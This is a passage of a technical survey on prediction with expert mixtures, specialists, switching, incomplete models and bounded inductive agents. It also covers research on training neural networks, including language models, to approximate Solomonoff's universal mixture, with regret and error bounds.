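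For binary outcomes, *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) describes an algorithm that bounds regret in both kinds of loss at once. Its regret relative to $N$ forecasters is at most $\ln(2N)$ in log loss and half that in squared error. With 1,000 forecasters, the bounds are about 7.6 nats (11 bits) in log loss and 3.8 in squared error.

### Specialists and switching

A hypothesis may predict one part of the data well and be useless for the rest. In the first section's stream of films, for example, a simple rule predicts the label after each film but not the film itself. A *specialist* is a hypothesis that predicts at some steps and abstains at the others.

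The mixture averages the specialists that are active at the current step. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) assigns each inactive specialist the mixture's own loss, as if it had made the same forecast as the mixture. The specialist's weight then stays the same, and the losses at those steps cancel when we compare its total loss with the mixture's, so the usual bound holds over the steps at which the specialist was active.

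With 1,000 equally weighted specialists, the mixture's regret relative to any one of them is less than 10 bits over all that specialist's forecasts. If one specialist correctly predicts every film label with certainty, the mixture guesses fewer than ten labels wrong, however unpredictable the films are. The computation is proportional to the number of active specialists. The guarantee requires specialists that can recognise when to make a forecast, and it does not ensure good predictions at steps where only poor specialists are active.

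This also lets a predictor add hypotheses over time. We can treat a hypothesis added late as a specialist that was inactive until then, as long as we reserve some prior weight for it. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) uses specialists to combine temperature forecasts.

Sometimes different hypotheses are best at different times. A mixture can include every possible sequence of switches between them, just as the switching version of CTW does for trees. The *Fixed Share* method computes such a mixture efficiently. After each Bayesian update, it moves a small fraction of each hypothesis's weight to the others, so a hypothesis that performed badly for a long time can recover quickly. *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) proves the method's standard regret bound, which Herbster and Warmuth published in 1998.

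Suppose the best sequence of forecasts switches ten times among 1,000 models over a million observations. If the fraction is set to match that rate of switching, the regret is at most about 290 bits. About 10 of these specify the first model, 100 specify the later ones, and 180 specify when the switches happen. The computation per step is still proportional to the number of models.

The calculation is harder if each hypothesis learns only from the stretches of data assigned to it. *Freezing and Sleeping* (2010) notes that an exact mixture over all ways of dividing the data among the hypotheses would need an exponential amount of memory, and develops more efficient algorithms with their own regret bounds.

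### Incomplete models

Kosoy's *incomplete models* allow a hypothesis to describe some features of the data and leave the rest unspecified. Formally, an incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning the set contains every weighted average of its members. A source satisfies the model if its distribution is in the set.

For example, an incomplete model might specify only that every second bit repeats the one before it. The other bits can come from a source far too complex for the predictor, or from an opponent who reacts to the forecasts. For binary data, specialists that forecast every second bit could learn this pattern one step at a time. But incomplete models can also represent claims such as "the next number is odd" or "each of the three outcomes has a probability of at least 10%".

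Kosoy proved that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge with probability one to every model on the list that the source satisfies. In the repeating example, the probability this forecaster gives to a repetition approaches one, including for pairs some fixed distance ahead. Ordinary regret guarantees generally cover only short-term forecasts.

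The proof uses a betting market like the one in logical induction. If a forecast lies outside a model's set, some bet is fair according to the forecast but profitable on average under every distribution in the set. Suppose a 1 has just occurred, the model predicts another, and the forecast gives that a probability of only 90%. A gambler can then pay 90 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the model is right. The forecaster sets probabilities that no gambler can exploit, so it can't keep offering such bets.

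The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Kosoy does not analyse the computation required. The proof shows that suitable forecasts exist but doesn't give a practical way to find them, so the result offers no guarantee for a fixed amount of computation.

### Decisions based on tested promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) considers decisions instead of forecasts. In each round, an agent chooses one of several options, estimates the reward it will get, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward.

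A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not be higher on average than its rewards in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent estimates, the agent must have tested the hypothesis's recommendations and found that the rewards fall short of the predictions by a total that keeps growing.

Suppose one option pays the binary digit of π at position $2^t$ in round $t$, while the other pays a known amount. If the agent can't predict these digits and half of them are 1s, a hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.49 will earn more than 0.49 on average when tested. The agent's estimate must therefore be at least 0.49 in all but finitely many rounds. The same holds for every promise below one half. To earn what it estimates, the agent has to learn to take the digit when the known amount is below one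 half and to decline it when the amount is above one half.

The theory also covers environments that predict the agent. In one example, the first option always pays 0.5, and the second pays 1 only if the agent's program chooses the first. Whenever the agent takes the first option, it misses a reward of 1, but the second option would pay nothing if the agent's program chose it instead. No deterministic agent can keep its regret low here. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 0.5, because a hypothesis that predicts a reward of 0.5 for this choice is always correct.

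Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in each round. Every hypothesis has some wealth and can't promise more than it has. The agent follows the hypothesis with the highest promise, and that hypothesis pays the promised amount and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.8 and earns 0.5 loses 0.3 each time it wins. Small allowances let it try again later. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity, but the average amount handed out per round goes to zero, so they don't lead to lasting overestimates.

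If each hypothesis takes on the order of $g(t)$ steps in round $t$, the agent can run in $g(t)\,q(t)$ steps, where $q$ can grow as slowly as one likes. Apart from trivial cases, it can't run in order $g(t)$ steps, as its hypotheses do. A slower-growing $q$ reduces the overhead but also slows learning, because the agent has time for fewer hypotheses. If $q(t)$ is $\log_2 t$, it has time for only about 20 in round one million.

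The agent's average reward eventually matches or exceeds the reward that any efficiently recognisable option guarantees. If such an option's rewards look random to the agent, the agent eventually does at least as well as that option's average reward. There is no bound on how many rounds this takes. The criterion counts only the current round's reward, so it doesn't protect the agent from choices that make its later options worse.

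## Neural networks trained to imitate the universal mixture

A predictor that mixes many hypotheses normally has to run all of them for every forecast. An alternative is to train a neural network in advance to reproduce the mixture's forecasts. Training may take an enormous amount of computation, but each forecast afterwards takes only one pass through the network. This is called *amortisation*, because the computation used in training is spread over all later forecasts.

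### Why log loss leads to the mixture

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. To train one as a universal predictor, we pick a source ν at random with probability $w_\nu$, generate a sequence from it, and adjust the parameters to lower the network's log loss on that sequence. We repeat this millions of times, picking a new source each time. The network's input never includes the identity of the source.

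Suppose half the training sequences come from a coin that gives 1 with 90% probability and half from a coin that gives 1 with 10% probability. Among the sequences that begin with a 1, 90% come from the first coin, so another 1 follows with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Bayes' rule gives this same forecast, which minimizes expected log loss. The Bayesian forecast also minimizes expected log loss after any longer prefix.

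In general, the expected log loss of a predictor ρ on training sequences of $n$ symbols is

$$H(\xi)+D(\xi\,\|\,\rho),$$

where $H(\xi)$ is the entropy of the mixture ξ and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, both over $n$ symbols. Only the second term depends on ρ, and it is zero only if ρ matches the mixture. A network that reaches the minimum therefore makes the mixture's forecasts without storing a list of sources or applying Bayes' rule explicitly. Its parameters stay fixed after training, and it adapts to new data only through the internal values it computes while reading them.

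This argument assumes that some setting of the parameters represents the mixture and that training finds it. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya et al., 2026) reviews experiments that tested both assumptions on mixtures that can be computed exactly. In one experiment, the data came from a coin whose bias changed at unknown times, and the exact mixture was computed by partition tree weighting. The trained networks' total log loss over 256 bits was within about 0.01 nats of the exact algorithm's. Like that algorithm, the networks did worse when the bias changed in a different pattern than in the training data, because the training data determine the prior.

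Amortisation can also replace an explicit search. The review describes a network trained on 10 million chess games whose positions had been evaluated by a strong chess program. The network played well without looking ahead move by move, even in positions it had not been trained on. The largest version, with 270 million parameters, did not match the program that evaluated the positions.

Training can also shorten a search without replacing it. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* considers a solver that guesses solutions from a learned distribution. As in OOPS, which reuses earlier code, the search becomes faster because pieces of code that are often useful get shorter descriptions.

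### Training on the output of random programs

For a network to learn to imitate M in this way, its training sequences have to come from M or something close to it. This is feasible because training needs only samples, and a time-bounded universal distribution is easy to sample from even though its probabilities are hard to compute. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues were the first to train networks on such samples, in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They proved that the distribution of the samples converges to M as the limits on program length, running time and output length all grow.

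The programs used a variant of a minimal programming language with seven instructions. Two move a pointer along a memory tape, two raise or lower the number at the pointer, one prints that number, and two mark the beginning and end of a loop. The output alphabet had 17 symbols. The sampler drew each instruction only when the running program reached it, so it didn't waste time on code that would be skipped. Each program ran for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and could print up to 256 symbols. If it printed fewer, only those symbols counted towards the loss, so the networks were trained to approximate the version of M that includes Solomonoff's correction for lost probability.

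Few random programs print interesting, irregular patterns, so Grau-Moya and colleagues built a second sampler. It drew each instruction with probabilities that depended on the previous two instructions and had been fitted to interesting programs. This raised the share of interesting outputs from 0.02% to 2.5%. They proved that the samples still come from a universal prior, for some choice of universal machine, if the sampler's distribution over inputs is computable, gives every finite program a positive probability and gives every infinite input a probability of zero.

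That distribution must also not lose any probability. If a program of $\ell$ bits gets a weight of $4^{-\ell}$ instead of $2^{-\ell}$, the forecasts for a fair coin fall below 1/3 infinitely often. The same double penalty on length causes difficulty for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ on random sources. The reported experiments used the original sampler because the improved one was ready too late.

### What the networks learned

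Grau-Moya and colleagues compared five types of network. Four were recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry a fixed amount of memory forward: a plain version, one with an added stack, one with an added tape, and the LSTM, which is designed to retain information for longer. The fifth was the transformer, used in most language models, which combines information from all earlier symbols at each step. The researchers trained three sizes of each type and used 64 million sequences for each network.

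| Data for training and testing | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random context-tree sources of depth up to 24 | CTW, the exact mixture | The largest transformer and LSTM matched it |
| 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers | The correct answers | The largest transformer did best by a clear margin |
| Outputs of random programs | An upper limit on the log loss of M | Every network did better than the limit |

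Larger networks generally had lower regret on all three kinds of data. The first result is the strongest evidence of amortisation, because the exact answer is known and the largest transformer's forecasts nearly matched it even on individual sequences.

The third result is harder to interpret. M can't be computed, so Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated an upper limit on its loss from the program that had generated each sequence. They removed redundant instructions and counted $\log_2 7$, or about 2.8 bits, for each one left, so a program with 20 remaining instructions gives a limit of about 56 bits. The networks' loss was below this limit, although they had no access to the program. But M's loss may also be far below it, because M adds up the weights of all programs that print the same output, and a regular output has many. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the limit loose. The result shows that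 the networks learned much of the structure in the data, but not how close they came to M.

They also tested whether training on random programs helps with the other two kinds of data. Transformers became slightly more accurate on the algorithmic tasks, and LSTMs benefited most on the context-tree sources. These gains were measured against a predictor that gives every symbol the same probability, so they are modest evidence of a general ability.

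The clearest failure was that of the transformers on sequences longer than those in training. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, their forecasts deteriorated rapidly after step 256, and they often performed ten times worse than the other networks. LSTMs performed best. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the transformers failed because the numbers that encode each symbol's position were outside the range seen in training. CTW has no such limit, and M's error bound holds for endless sequences, but the argument for amortisation covers only the lengths used in training.

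The predictor in these experiments also had far more computation than its sources. A program took at most 1,000 steps to print its whole output, while the largest transformer's attention layers alone perform roughly 1.6 million multiplications for each symbol. But Grau-Moya and colleagues note that imitating a program of $s$ steps would naively take a network with about $s$ layers, although some computations have shortcuts that need far fewer. The largest transformer had six layers. To predict the cellular automaton that needs a million ticks between recordings, such a network would have to learn a shortcut, which may not exist.

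### Small average error and large error on rare sources

Real training stops short of the minimum, and this can matter much more for some sources than for others. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, measured the effect in terms of the training gap

$$\eta=D(\xi\,\|\,\rho),$$

the number of bits by which the network's expected log loss on a whole training sequence exceeds the mixture's. They proved that on a source μ with prior weight $w$, the network's total expected squared error is at most

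$$\frac{e\ln2}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}\right).$$

The first term is the usual loss from not knowing the source. The second is new and can be far larger. For example, training that left a gap of $\eta=0.001$ bits would be excellent, but for a source with $w=2^{-20}$, $\eta/w$ is about 1,049, while $\log_2(1/w)$ is 20. The factor in front is about 1.10, so the bound is about 1,172, compared with 13.9 for the exact mixture.

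The large bound reflects errors that a network can actually make, as Li and Teng show with a prefix that is rare in training but certain under one source. Suppose that the mixture contains $2^{20}$ equally weighted sources, each of which prints its own 20-bit string and then zeros forever. After 20 bits, the exact mixture puts all its weight on one source and predicts only zeros. A network could match the mixture's predictions everywhere except after one 20-bit string, where it gives 0 and 1 equal probability for the next 1,048 bits.

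Only about one training sequence in a million begins with that string. The error adds one bit of log loss at each of the 1,048 steps, but the total, averaged over all training sequences, is $1{,}048\times2^{-20}$, just under 0.001 bits. On the source that prints the string, however, each of those forecasts has a squared error of 1/2, which adds 524 to the mixture's own error of 10 during the first 20 bits.

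For the universal mixture, Li and Teng proved that infinitely many sources allow an error of order $\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$. For a source of 100 bits, keeping $\eta/w$ at about 100 requires a gap $\eta$ of about $8\times10^{-29}$ bits. Levin search needs a factor of about $2^{100}$ in running time for such a source, and training needs a similar factor in accuracy.

When the source is drawn from the prior, the network's expected total squared error exceeds the mixture's by at most $\eta\ln2$, which is about 0.0007 when the gap $\eta$ is 0.001 bits. This follows because the mixture's forecast is the weighted average of the sources' probabilities, and the mean squared distance from a set of numbers to any value is their variance plus the squared distance from that value to their mean. The average extra error is therefore the squared difference between the network's forecasts and the mixture's, summed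 over time. In the example, the error of 524 on one source in $2^{20}$ raises the average by 0.0005.

This distinction corrects a formula in the 2026 review. Genewein and colleagues split a network's log loss on a source into the source's entropy, the extra loss of M, and the divergence between M and the network. This equation holds only on average over the prior. On data from a particular source, the network's extra loss relative to M can be larger than the divergence by a factor of up to about $1/w$.

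The result also shows why training gives a network almost no incentive to learn a pseudorandom generator, even if its output were easy to extrapolate. A generator with 500 bits of code has a weight of about $2^{-500}$. If the network treats a million of the generator's output bits as random, the training gap grows by only about $3\times10^{-145}$ bits.

### When the test sources differ from the training sources

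Between the average over all sources and the worst single source, Li and Teng consider a test distribution that gives no source more than $C$ times its training weight. Compared with the exact mixture for the test distribution, the network's average total squared error is higher by at most

$$\ln2\left(\sqrt{\log_2 C}+\sqrt{C\eta}\right)^2.$$

With a training gap of 0.001 bits, this gives:

| Test distribution | $C$ | Limit on the extra error |
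|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 1 | 0.0007 |
| Some sources up to 1,000 times as common | 1,000 | 12 |
| A single source with a training weight of $2^{-20}$ | $2^{20}$ | 941 |

The last row is a slightly better bound than the 1,172 above.

Adding more data from an important but rare group of sources can therefore protect that group. If the group supplies 10% of the training sequences, $C$ is at most 10 for tests on it, and the limit is about 2.6 however rare the group was originally. This assumes that the training gap on the new mixture is still 0.001 bits.

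Changing the reference machine also changes the test distribution, and this can raise the network's error bound much more than M's. If program lengths on the two machines differ by up to $c$ bits, $C$ can be as large as $4^c$. A ten-bit difference allows a $C$ of about a million, as in the last row of the table, but raises M's own error bound by about 7. With the 1,000-bit interpreter from the first section, the limit on $C$ is far too large to be useful.

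Li and Teng also propose a different training objective. Minimising the average square of each sequence's log loss, instead of the loss itself, puts more emphasis on rare sequences with large losses. Up to constant factors, the error bound on a single source over $n$ symbols then becomes

$$\log\frac1w+\log n+\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{w}},$$

where η is the gap in the new objective. If η is again 0.001, the last term is about 32 for a source of weight $2^{-20}$. This is a theoretical proposal, and the gap that training can reach may be larger for the new objective.

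In their result for finite training data, the part of the error due to having a finite sample falls exponentially with the number of training sequences, but the proven rate can be extremely slow because it depends on the square of the probability of the least likely sequence. If every 256-bit sequence is possible, that probability is at most $2^{-256}$, and the bound gives no useful limit on the error until there are more than $10^{154}$ training sequences. Testing on longer sequences than those used in training remains an open problem.

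Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft the proofs, then checked them. Most of the argument depends on the rare-prefix construction and the average-case identity, which are short enough to verify by hand.

### Whether training finds short programs

Another approach is to change the training objective so that it directly favours simple networks. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) studies objectives that apply the minimum description length principle to networks. These objectives add the number of bits needed to describe the network's parameters to the number needed to encode the data using the network's forecasts.

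It is hard to decide how many bits to count for a setting of the parameters. Writing out every parameter in full makes a large network look complicated even if it computes something simple. Shaw and colleagues wanted a measure that assigns a network roughly as many bits as the shortest program for the same function.

They proved that such measures exist for transformers by showing how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine. Extra symbols placed before the input contain the program, and the rest of the network acts as an interpreter. The number of layers grows in proportion to the program's running time, and the number of extra symbols grows in proportion to its memory. A program of $|z|$ bits can have a description length of $|z|$ bits plus a constant, because the interpreter is the same for every program. As the limits on time and memory grow, the shortest total description becomes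 at most a constant longer than under any other scheme of this kind.

If all layers share the same parameters, a longer running time requires more computation but doesn't add to the description length. A program that runs for a billion steps, for example, needs on the order of a billion layers. The objective is therefore closer to Kolmogorov complexity with a time limit than to Kt complexity, which rises by one bit each time the running time doubles.

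This first measure is tied to one particular simulation of a Turing machine and is hard to optimise. Shaw and colleagues therefore constructed a second measure that ordinary gradient-based training can optimise. It treats parameters as uncertain and gives them a shorter description if they cluster around a few shared values. They proved that it has the same kind of guarantee.

Shaw and colleagues tested this objective on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. A short program solves it for strings of any length, but transformers trained in the usual way can fit the training strings and still often fail on longer ones. The researchers started training from random parameters, as is normal, and also started one network from a solution they had constructed by hand.

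| Starting parameters | Training objective | Bits for the parameters | Bits for the training answers | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Answers only | Not counted | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Both lengths | 2.8 million | 240 | 60.4% |
| Constructed by hand | Both lengths | 870 | 0 | 100% |

The objective favours the right solution, whose total length is more than 3,000 times shorter than that of the solution training found from a random start, but standard training failed to reach it. Training failed in the same way on a much smaller network that only had to copy its input. In that network, the shared values that should have given the parameters a short description had merged into a single broad cluster.

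Two small tasks don't show that training always misses short programs, and a better optimiser might find them. But the experiment does illustrate that a theorem about the minimum of an objective doesn't guarantee that training will get close to it. Amortisation moves the search for good programs from prediction to training, where it can still fail.

### Language models as approximations of Solomonoff induction

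Language models are large networks trained to predict text by minimising log loss, so some researchers have described them as approximations of Solomonoff induction. *Understanding is Compression* (2024) makes the strongest claim, that large models make it possible to "bypass the uncomputable Solomonoff priors". Grau-Moya and colleagues say more cautiously that the models' ability to learn from examples in their input could be seen as a sign of a rough approximation. Genewein and colleagues suggest that collecting diverse text and code amounts to sampling from a strongly biased but approximately universal distribution.

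*Understanding is Compression* relies on the theorem that a fully trained model converges to the Bayes-optimal predictor. But this predictor is the mixture over the sources in the training data, which need not resemble M. Its forecasts converge to those of the true source if that source is in the mixture. The theorem also assumes full training, which excludes the gap that Li and Teng analyse. A trained network can make predictions without computing M, but it lacks M's guarantee because, like every computable predictor, it has a diagonal source.

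The claim about text is an analogy. People do not write by running random programs, and no one has proved that the distribution of internet text gives every computable source a reasonable weight. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that even vast collections of human data don't cover the outputs of all computable programs.

There is some experimental evidence for broad ability. The review reports that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, compressed images to 48.0% of their original size and audio to 21.0%, although it had been trained only on text. PNG, a specialised image format, reached 61.7%, and FLAC, a specialised audio format, reached 30.3%. Chinchilla's figures exclude the size of the model, which would be 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, compared with one gigabyte of test data. This makes it impractical for compressing one gigabyte, but doesn't make its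 predictions less accurate.

This kind of transfer seems to depend on model size. In *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) found that small transformers can learn to compress several kinds of data well but generally transfer poorly to kinds they were not trained on. According to the review, these models had up to 20 million parameters and beat standard compressors on familiar kinds of data, even when the model's own size was counted as part of the compressed size. Nobody knows at what size between 20 million and several billion parameters the transfer begins, or how much it depends on the training data.

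Other evidence suggests that language models do not follow Bayes' rule closely. A Bayesian forecaster's present forecast equals the average of the forecasts it expects to make later. The review cites tests in which leading language models systematically violated this condition on data whose order carries no information. Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the minimum of the training loss. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but it also means we can infer little about any particular model from the theorem alone.

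As Sterkenburg argued, any computable predictor can count as an approximation of M, so the claim that language models approximate M would be informative only with a stated reference machine and a measured training gap η. Measuring that gap for a language model would require the exact forecasts of a mixture far too large to compute.
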